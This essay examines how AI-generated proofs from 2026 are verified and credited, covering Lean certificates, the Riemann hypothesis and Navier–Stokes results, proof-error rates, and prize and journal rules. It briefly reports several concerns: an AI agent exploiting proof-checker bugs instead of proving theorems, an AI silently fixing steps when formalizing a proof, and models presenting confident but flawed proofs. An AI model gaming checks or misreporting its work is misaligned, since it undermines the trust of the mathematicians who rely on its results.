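Hadamard's conjecture, from 1893, says that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. Eliahou (2025), in *A 64-modular Hadamard matrix of order 668*, notes that 668 had been the smallest unsolved order since 2005. The usual constructions in *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (2026) either need *n* − 1 or *n*/2 − 1 to be a prime power or double a smaller matrix. None works for 668, because 667 = 23 × 29 and 333 = 9 × 37 are not prime powers, and half of 668 is not a multiple of 4. Eliahou came close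 with a matrix in which the dot product of every two different rows is a multiple of 64, though not always the required zero.

On 12 August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced in a post on X a Hadamard matrix of order 668. He had found it with two other people and Claude, along with matrices for all the other missing orders up to 2,000. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) quotes his description of the work as "weekend fun."

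A grid with 668 rows has 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows. Each pair takes 668 multiplications, so the whole test takes about 149 million, which a laptop can do in about a second. Anyone who distrusts other people's programs can write their own in a few lines. If Alpöge had mistyped one sign, the test would have caught it, because that row's sum with each of the other 667 rows would have been 2 or −2 instead of zero.

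*New Hadamard matrices* reports that some mathematicians were annoyed by this "one-tweet mathematics," in which the post contains the whole result. A paper might explain how Alpöge and his collaborators found the matrix, but it isn't needed to confirm that the matrix is correct.

Few theorems can be checked so simply. If no Hadamard matrix of order 668 had existed, proving this by brute force would have meant checking 2^446,224 grids. The full conjecture covers infinitely many orders, so no list of matrices can prove it. Most of OpenAI's October results are general proofs, and even a counterexample can be infinite, like Astra's group that is not sofic. A computer can't test an infinite object entry by entry, so somebody has to prove that it has the right properties.

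### What a Lean certificate settles

A Lean certificate lets a computer check theorems of any kind. It settles that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking four questions before relying on a certificate, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
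2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A computer can answer the last three, but the first requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean compiles the statement without an error, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

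Nobody could get a certificate for that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally gives a theorem two conditions that nothing can satisfy at once, Lean will accept a very short proof, because the theorem then applies to nothing.

A formal statement can take a lot of work to read when Mathlib lacks the definitions. Buzzard mentions a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has also announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that mathematicians cited for about twenty years before its proof was complete. The definitions a reader needs take up about 5,600 lines and include those of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked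 these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, because omitting or misdefining a group would probably make the theorem false, and so unprovable.

A certificate may also cover less than its paper. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Excluding those 38 or so cases leaves about 252 main theorems with certificates, fewer than the 300 that OpenAI gave in October, although the two counts may use different units.

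The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar programs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

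### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four of Buzzard's tests within about a day. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released the 17 million lines of Lean with only a four-page note. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

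The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. It states that every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have known to be zeros since Riemann. It also excludes *s* = 1, where the function has no finite value and Mathlib has to assign one. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement before the proof existed.

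Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error and published a log of his checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. No step was therefore skipped with "sorry", which Lean records as an extra axiom. Volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

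Several checkers then accepted the proof itself. One, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche, bundled with Lean, had returned no verdict because it couldn't handle one type of definition in the proof. Anyone with a fast computer and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the quickest check in a few minutes, so people who doubt the proof can test it themselves, as they can with the Hadamard matrix.

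Sutherland's checks also covered four more theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for all Dirichlet *L*-functions.

### What a certificate leaves unexplained

No one learns from these checks why the Riemann hypothesis is true. In his note, Alpöge said that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Even at a hundred pages a day, which is far too fast for difficult mathematics, a reader would need more than a year and a half to get through 60,000 pages.

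Even when a certificate comes with a readable manuscript, the two may contain different proofs. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two ways an AI might turn a written proof into Lean. It might translate the proof faithfully, step by step, or it might use the text as a rough guide and write whatever Lean will accept. In the second case, the AI could replace a wrong step with a correct one without saying so, leaving the error in the manuscript. They argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's theorem about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one.

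This is a good reason for readers not to trust every line of a manuscript just because its theorem has a certificate, particularly if they want to reuse the method, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst possible texts, so it gives little indication of how often a translation goes wrong in practice.

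### Expert readers

Expert readers can judge both the theorem and the explanation, but they are slow and can miss things. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls in ordinary space. The proof relied on large computer calculations, and after about four years the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check everything. Hales then led a project that finished formalizing the proof in 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability."

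Finding an error in a proof is much quicker than establishing that it has none. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also attempted to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems within hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Masullo himself described the draft as far from ready. One serious gap was enough to show that the proof was incomplete, but confirming that it was correct would have required checking all 940 pages.

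### How often AI manuscripts are wrong

The First Proof challenge provides some of the best evidence of how often AI systems write incorrect proofs. In its first round, in February 2026, everyone had a week to try to prove ten lemmas with AI, each of which had a proof of at most five pages.

Before the round, the organizers had tried the best public models. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. One of those two was nearly identical to an existing proof. The models failed on another problem even though a sketch of its proof was available online.

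OpenAI did better with an unreleased model and some feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Other mathematicians found possible gaps, and OpenAI withdrew its claim for one of the six. By March, Scientific American reported that the other five appeared to be right. Google's system, Aletheia, seemed to have solved six, although experts disagreed about one of them. Together, the two companies had solved about eight of the problems, at least partially.

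In February, 80% of the public models' proofs were wrong, and so were half of OpenAI's. Even among the six that OpenAI had picked out, one was wrong. The errors were hard to spot. Models cited theorems from the literature in a stronger form than anyone had proved, or made a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said that some were mistakes no human who knew the terminology would make. A referee who looks where people usually go wrong could easily miss such mistakes.

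The organizers ran the second round themselves, testing ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams in Europe, at UCLA and at Princeton had built on public models (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without help. The organizers had already screened the problems with several weaker models, which solved none of them.

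One system did not answer one problem, which left 39 solutions. Thirty experts graded them on 4 and 5 June without knowing which system had written each one, and each solution had two or three referees. To pass, a solution had to be essentially flawless or need only minor corrections.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and on a problem in metric geometry no system made progress. Seven out of ten overstates how often the systems succeeded, because a problem counted if any of the four systems solved it. The three unsolved problems account for at least 11 failed solutions, and one system failed on a problem that the other three solved, so at least 12 of the 39 solutions (31%) failed. The real number was probably higher.

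Referees noticed that the solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one, sometimes by calling it a standard argument. Length and polish are therefore poor signs that a proof is right. But the best work was impressive, and one system solved a problem about random differential equations in a way the people who posed it had not thought of.

These scores are from February and June 2026, so we can't use them to infer the error rate in OpenAI's October manuscripts. Newer models are much stronger, which would tend to lower the rate, but the October problems were also much harder than the First Proof lemmas, which would tend to raise it. Referees could estimate the rate by grading a random sample of the unformalized manuscripts. A sample of 60 would give an estimate accurate to within about 13 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

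### Proofs that depend on unchecked proofs

Errors matter more when one unchecked proof relies on others. Suppose a proof uses three unchecked results, each 90% likely to be right. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With ten such results, it falls to about 35%.

If the same model wrote all three results, their errors may well be related, because it could misunderstand the same definition each time. This raises the chance that all three are right, up to 90% if they are always right or wrong together. The chance is lowest, at 70%, if no two are ever wrong together, because the three 10% risks then add up to 30%. The 73% figure is therefore close to the bottom of the possible range.

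A reader can use the same arithmetic to decide what to check first. Confirming one of the three results raises the probability from 73% to 81%, and confirming two raises it to 90%. If one result looks much weaker than the others, confirming that one raises the probability most.

#### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

OpenAI's October manuscript, which argues that no algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other manuscripts from the same release. According to Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) in *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, OpenAI uses one, on elliptic curves, to show that certain equations have the solutions the proof needs. It uses the other, which proves a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, to limit how large certain numbers can be.

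Xie points out that the Fontaine–Mazur manuscript in turn relies on a preprint that Thorne released in August. If each of the four papers is 90% likely to be right, and their errors are unrelated, the whole proof has a 66% chance of being right. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for these papers.

As of 19 November, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, knew of nobody who had verified OpenAI's proof. But the theorem is now much more secure, because *A Diophantine definition of Z in Q* (Bhargava and Burungale, 2026) proves a stronger result without using either of the two companion manuscripts. It gives polynomial conditions on a fraction *q* that have a solution in fractions exactly when *q* is a whole number. Adding these conditions for each unknown in an equation turns a question about whole-number solutions into a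 question about solutions in fractions. An algorithm that could decide whether any equation has a solution in fractions could therefore also decide whether any equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do the latter.

Bhargava and Burungale took their general approach from OpenAI's manuscript and replaced its two doubtful inputs with earlier theorems by other mathematicians. Pasten and Vidaux think it is safe to assume that the new proof is complete, and use it in their own work. The proof has not yet been accepted by a journal or certified in Lean.

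The other responses to OpenAI's manuscript vary in what they assume. An AI-generated proof that Glazer released on 5 November doesn't rely on any of OpenAI's results, but researchers were still checking it two weeks later. Another, by Farhangi, assumes that all three OpenAI manuscripts are correct, so it can be no more reliable than they are. Kozachinskiy and colleagues wrote a short version that assumes three well-known conjectures. Their theorem is conditional, but a specialist can read the proof in an afternoon and see exactly what it assumes.

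Some mathematicians built on OpenAI's result without waiting for its proof to be checked. *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (October 2026) describes the problem as solved by OpenAI and shows that no algorithm exists even for equations with 38 unknowns. Later work that needs only OpenAI's conclusion can now cite Bhargava and Burungale instead, but work that uses the details of OpenAI's construction still depends on the unchecked manuscripts.

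### Weighting proofs by the checks they have passed

A reader with hundreds of manuscripts needs a rough way to decide how far to trust each one. The weights below estimate only the chance that a proof is correct, not how interesting or clear it is.

| Check | Weight |
|---|---|
| Anyone can test the object, or the proof has a certificate and experts have confirmed the formal statement | 1 |
| The proof has a certificate, but nobody has compared its statement with the paper's main theorem | 1 for the formal statement, about 0.87 for the main theorem |
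| Independent experts have read the whole proof | about 0.95 |
| Only the people who released the proof have picked it out as probably right | about 0.8 |
| None | the success rate of a similar model in the latest graded test |

The 0.87 comes from Buzzard's count, in which about 252 of 290 Lean files stated the main theorem. The 0.8 is based on only six solutions, OpenAI's chosen ones in February, and five held up, so it could easily be too high or too low. The 0.95 is a judgment based on cases like Kepler's conjecture, where careful referees were nearly certain, and the classification of finite simple groups, where specialists missed a serious gap. If a proof relies on other unchecked results, the reader should multiply their weights together.

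With these weights, OpenAI's three manuscripts on Hilbert's tenth problem get 0.8 each, or about 0.5 for all three together. If experts have read all of Bhargava and Burungale's proof, it gets 0.95, and so does the theorem. A reader can therefore rely on the theorem and still doubt its first proof.

One objection to this rule is that it favors subjects that Mathlib covers well. A number theorist can often state a theorem in a few lines of Lean, while someone who works on the Hodge conjecture first needs thousands of lines of new definitions. Two equally good proofs could then get different weights because Mathlib covers one subject better than the other.

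For a single proof, the difference is justified because anyone who relies on the unformalized one today is taking a larger risk. The objection is stronger against comparisons between whole subjects, especially those that count only certified theorems. Adding up the weights avoids most of the problem, since ten separate manuscripts at 0.8 then count as eight theorems instead of none. Some of the problem remains because models may be less reliable in some subjects than in others. In June, the First Proof systems succeeded on several problems but made no substantial progress in metric geometry, so a weight based on their average would have been too high for that subject.

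## Acceptance and credit: the rules of prizes, journals and mathematicians' bodies

Prize committees and journal editors have to decide whether a proof is right and who deserves credit for it. AI proofs make the second decision difficult because the system that found the argument can't take responsibility for it. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, points out that publishing a paper used to announce a result, identify the people behind it and show that they understood it. Most current rules assume that the people who announce a result also produced it and understand it.

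### Credit in exchange for disclosure

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists often dispute who discovered something first because of the way science rewards them. A scientist who publishes a discovery gives up exclusive use of it and keeps only the recognition for having made it, so she has good reason to care whether other people agree that she was first. Merton thought vanity was not a good enough explanation, because modest people joined these disputes, and so did bystanders with nothing to gain.

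The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David turned this into an argument about incentives in 1994. A funder can't easily see how hard a researcher is working, so it makes sense to reward results, and to reward whoever gets them first, because a second discovery of the same theorem adds little. Researchers have to disclose a result to show that they were first, so the reward encourages them to share discoveries as well as make them. But the runner-up gets almost nothing, which leads people to race each other and duplicate work.

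Diffie and Hellman got the credit for ideas that Ellis had developed at GCHQ years earlier because they published first. The incentive to publish is weaker for an AI company, which can profit from a theorem in other ways. If the company mainly wants to advertise its model, an announcement may work nearly as well as a complete proof.

### Announcements without proofs

In 1993 the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn described two problems that can arise when someone takes credit for a theorem before supplying a proof. Whoever later works out the details gets little credit for months of work, so nobody volunteers. Other mathematicians also can't safely build on the theorem, because they don't know which parts are reliable. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label such work as incomplete and the community to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever eventually supplied the proof.

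One of their examples was Thurston's theorem about Haken manifolds, and he wrote his essay on proof and progress partly in reply. His case fits their argument poorly, because his years of notes and talks gave his colleagues far more than an announcement.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis gives a clearer example from his own career. He thought of what he considers his best theorem on the morning of his last invited conference talk, in Lausanne, and had time only to add it as an informal remark at the bottom of his final slide. He had already left academia to start a company, and he hoped that some young mathematician would write a proof. He now calls this stupid, because once he had claimed the theorem, nobody else had much reason to write the proof.

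Bessis never submitted his second-best result to a journal either, but he did put it in a preprint, leaving out hundreds of pages of routine groundwork. Other authors have still cited the preprint dozens of times, and its definitions appear in a 700-page book that supplied much of the missing groundwork. Neither result appeared in a journal, so journal publication doesn't explain the difference. Readers of the preprint had definitions they could use, while the slide contained only a claim. This is one man's account of two results, but it fits what Jaffe and Quinn would have predicted.

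By late September 2026, OpenAI had said that it had many new results but had given no details. A group of mathematicians asked their colleagues how AI companies should release such work and received more than 600 replies. In its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It wants companies that do so anyway to release significant results as soon as possible and help pay for the work of understanding them. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money.

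OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. It followed some of the recommendations more closely than others:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Give the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Gave them for ten results |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Omitted close forerunners in roughly a quarter of the 38 families Xie examined |
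| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Formalized the main results of about 300 manuscripts, by its own count |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository |

A week was too short to change much, so the gaps don't show that OpenAI rejected the advice. OpenAI also avoided the worst problem with its earlier announcement by releasing full manuscripts, which let other mathematicians check and explain the proofs.

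### What journals and arXiv require

The *Submission Guidelines* of the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most prestigious journals in the field, require every manuscript to include a declaration of AI use. If an AI tool contributed an idea or a proof, the authors must describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. Authors must be human and take full responsibility for the paper, including its correctness and citations.

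In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that all journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures, and he includes one for his own essay. He used a model to find examples and legal precedents, to remind him of words and to help with the bibliography, and he wrote all the text himself. A disclosure this specific would have helped a mathematician who read a suspicious paper in September and found only a vague statement that AI had helped to prepare it. Editors still have to trust authors, since they usually cannot check what happened in a private chat.

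arXiv has similar rules. Authors must report significant use of AI tools, they can't list a tool as an author, and each of them is responsible for the whole paper. In May 2026 arXiv said that it would ban authors for a year if it found clear evidence that they had submitted unchecked AI output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of what would count, including references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. These are signs that nobody read the paper before submitting it. An author who uses AI to find a proof and then checks it carefully has nothing to fear from the ban.

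arXiv also limits each author to two new submissions a month. At that rate, one person would need about 30 years to post all of OpenAI's October manuscripts.

Journals have had policies on computer proofs for much longer. The American Mathematical Society asks authors to give enough detail for experts to validate the proof (*Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs*, 2017). The London Mathematical Society asks authors to state in the main text where they used a computer, and to make the code available (*Computer Aided Proofs*, 2024).

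The *Annals of Mathematics* sets out a more detailed policy on its *Editorial Board* page. It will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems, and it divides each proof into two parts. The human part reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check it in the usual way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors in the program and the machine. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code and output on its website.

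This policy works well for a proof like that of the four-color theorem, where people devised the strategy and a computer checked the cases. It doesn't fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a four-page note leaves hardly any human part for a referee to read. The computer part, though, has passed stricter checks than the policy requires. The certificate leaves no serious doubt about the theorem, so the *Annals* could reject such a proof only because it lacks an explanation.

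Journals accept AI-found proofs when people supply the explanation. Soon after OpenAI announced its unit-distance result in May, the startup Axiom said that five leading journals had accepted papers based on proofs by its system, AxiomProver. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate program checks. Human mathematicians then write an article to go with the checked proof. The figure of five comes from Axiom, which has an interest in it, but outsiders can eventually confirm whether the journals accepted the papers.

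People can also take responsibility for an AI proof that has no certificate. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five results about Banach spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space. They write that a model produced the arguments on its own, for difficult problems that people had selected. They then checked the proofs, fixed minor mistakes and rewrote the text. They call the results meaningful contributions in their own right, and they accept responsibility for any errors while being open about where the ideas came from. This arrangement seems sensible because readers know whom to ask about a doubtful step, and nobody has to pretend that the two mathematicians found the proofs.

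### The conditions for a Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems it named in 2000, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its current rules date from 2018 and appear in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). A solution has to pass through several stages:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes the solution.
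2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. Clay determines that the global mathematics community has generally accepted it. Clay can look at how many independent researchers have written about the solution, and at conferences and awards.
4. If Clay decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two or more experts in the area, and makes a decision after receiving their report.

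Clay doesn't accept submissions or requests to recognize a solution. It explains in its rules that a plausible solution to one of these problems would be "effectively unmissable."

Clay can relax its publication requirements if experts advise it that a published solution is likely to be correct. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three preprints and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote long accounts that filled in the details. Clay awarded him the prize in 2010 under an earlier version of the rules, and he turned it down.

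If a solution depends crucially on insights someone else published earlier, Clay can mention that work in the citation or give its author part of the prize. This rule became important in September 2026.

### The Navier–Stokes case

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = ν∇²**u** − ∇*p* + **f**,  ∇ · **u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, ν measures how sticky it is, and **f** is an outside force such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side gives the friction, pressure and outside force that cause it. The second equation means the fluid doesn't compress. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations for a fluid without friction.

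The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth. Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). In statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown in those same two settings.

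#### The work behind the proof

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing singular solutions for simpler fluid equations. Gamburd quotes Córdoba describing their work as "pencil and paper." Their method used rough forces, but the Clay prize requires a smooth one.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended this approach to smooth forces in a private collaboration that lasted nearly a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a proof that the Euler equations can blow up. Scientific American calls the result a monumental achievement, worthy of any award in mathematics. They confirmed the proof in Lean, but the models' written explanation was barely readable, so they began working through it step by step to produce a version others could follow.

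On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems and set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and found a proof in about 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalize and verify it. The computing cost millions of dollars, more than the prize is worth.

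OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on 8 September, with a 166-page manuscript and 616,000 lines of Lean. It shows that a fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth force acts on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying that this proves statements C and D of Clay's problem description. The theorem therefore answers the prize problem as Clay wrote it, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

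#### The dispute over credit

About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own results, and Buckmaster published a statement about how the two efforts had overlapped. According to his account, as summarized in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster had contacted OpenAI because of the rumors and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. OpenAI offered to let him publish first, or to have him write the paper presenting its result, but it did not want Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

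Buckmaster turned down both offers. The second would have given OpenAI's proof a human author, as journals require, but it would have misled readers about who had found it. A rule that authors must be human needs to be paired with a disclosure rule like the one at the *Annals*. Otherwise a company could comply by finding a respected mathematician to sign the paper.

Buckmaster also asked, without making an accusation, whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It also acknowledged the pair's priority on the Euler equations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed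 by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. If researchers decide they can't, they may become more secretive, which credit for disclosure should discourage.

The race also made the proofs harder to read. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making them readable, but they released them early because of the competition, and Buckmaster apologized for how badly written they were. Dasgupta and David's account would predict this kind of waste when only the first to disclose gets the reward.

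Gamburd describes OpenAI's proof as a derivative of the open literature and includes Alpöge and Buckmaster's repository among its starting points. The repository's role is doubtful because OpenAI's agents found the proof on 5 September, three days before the pair made their work public. The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is easier to establish, since their papers had been available for years and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea behind this approach.

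#### Clay's response

According to Gamburd, twenty-five Fields medalists published a declaration in response to the announcement within a week. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, says that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that Clay hopes for "waves of new human understanding" as people analyze the work. It describes the prize process as "deliberately unhurried."

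OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the prize. The Lean certificate settles the theorem either way, and Clay's rules have no procedure for claiming a prize. The Next Web nevertheless treats the statement as a reason to doubt the solution, arguing that a company with an unambiguous one would claim the money.

It is unclear whether anyone can now win the prize for this problem, because the rules don't mention AI. They allow Clay to award the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or make no award. Clay could use its rule about earlier insights to recognize Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But that rule is about including earlier authors in an award, so Clay would have to interpret it generously to give them the whole prize when the solver is a machine.

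### What Clay says is missing from the Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two weeks after Alpöge announced it. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and doesn't question the Lean check. The institute says that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and that it will follow progress closely.

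The word "required" is notable because the 2018 rules ask for general acceptance and don't list understanding as a condition. In the new statement, Clay explains that its principles concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding." For most of the history of mathematics, acceptance usually did come from understanding. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an exception, because experts accepted it before anyone could explain why it worked.

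Clay could reasonably distinguish accepting a theorem from accepting a solution. Mathematicians now accept that the hypothesis is true, but they haven't yet absorbed the argument through independent articles and conferences, as the rules seem to expect. Clay has sole authority to interpret its rules, so its reading will stand. Even on a more generous reading, the two-year wait after publication would prevent Clay from awarding a prize before December 2028.

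According to the statement, Clay wrote its rules when computers and formal verification were much less developed, but the principles behind them remain valid. A certificate can now establish correctness within hours, though the slow process still helps Clay find out the other things it wants to know, such as which earlier ideas the proof depends on and whether people can learn from it.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

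#### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June 2026 is the most widely supported statement of what mathematicians want to protect. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed it. It states that specific authors take credit for a result and are also responsible for its correctness. It adds that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof.

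The last point mattered when Dana Moshkovitz had trouble with the Unique Games manuscript. The paper was free, but she depended on OpenAI's own product to understand it.

The best reply to the Declaration is that its link between credit and responsibility is less necessary when a proof has a certificate. When readers can't check a proof themselves, they need an author to answer for it. Andrew Sutherland could vouch for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having found it or read it through. People still need to take responsibility for the formal statement, the citations and any explanation, but a different person can answer for each.

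The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire finds the Declaration too comforting. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he calls it "a well-muffled scream." He thinks it avoids saying what mathematicians stand to lose, which for him is the almost spiritual experience of creating new mathematics. Rules about credit can't do much about that loss, since a mathematician could get full credit and still miss the experience of finding the proof herself.

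#### Demonstration and certification

Gamburd distinguishes two meanings that the word "proof" has had for centuries. A demonstration happens only when someone is shown why a statement is true, while a certificate makes the statement certain without showing anyone why it is true. He quotes the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who compares the difference to that between climbing Mount Everest and being airdropped on the summit.

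Gamburd worries that a journal will one day publish, or a prize reward, a certified proof that is beyond human understanding. Mathematics would then contain "revealed" truths, which people would accept on the authority of the Lean checker and the company that owns the AI, as medieval believers accepted articles of faith. He does not object to computers in mathematics. In his view, people still understood why the theorem was true in earlier computer-assisted proofs, including those of the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture.

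He anticipates the objection that mathematicians already rely on many theorems they haven't checked. He answers that this trust is like accepting a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could read the proof. That justification doesn't apply to a proof that nobody can read.

This is a good answer to the objection, but the comparison with revelation goes too far. Unlike an article of faith, the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis can be tested in a few minutes by anyone with a fast computer, using a checker that the AI company had no part in writing. Once the certificate is public, it doesn't matter who owns the model that produced it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript also meets Gamburd's standard for a promissory note, since he accepts that people can presumably read its 166 pages.

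His distinction is more useful for describing what is missing. He criticizes Clay for writing that the Navier–Stokes problem has "apparently been settled" when nobody there had read the proof. But the phrase only describes an announcement, and Clay came close to his position in its December statement, which asked for human understanding as well as correctness.

#### Subtracting what AI can reproduce

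Some mathematicians would rather change how they measure human work. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that evaluators subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. The author would get credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem, finding the decisive reformulation, creating concepts or taking responsibility for the work. Evaluators would apply the same baseline to every paper, so they wouldn't need to guess who had secretly used AI.

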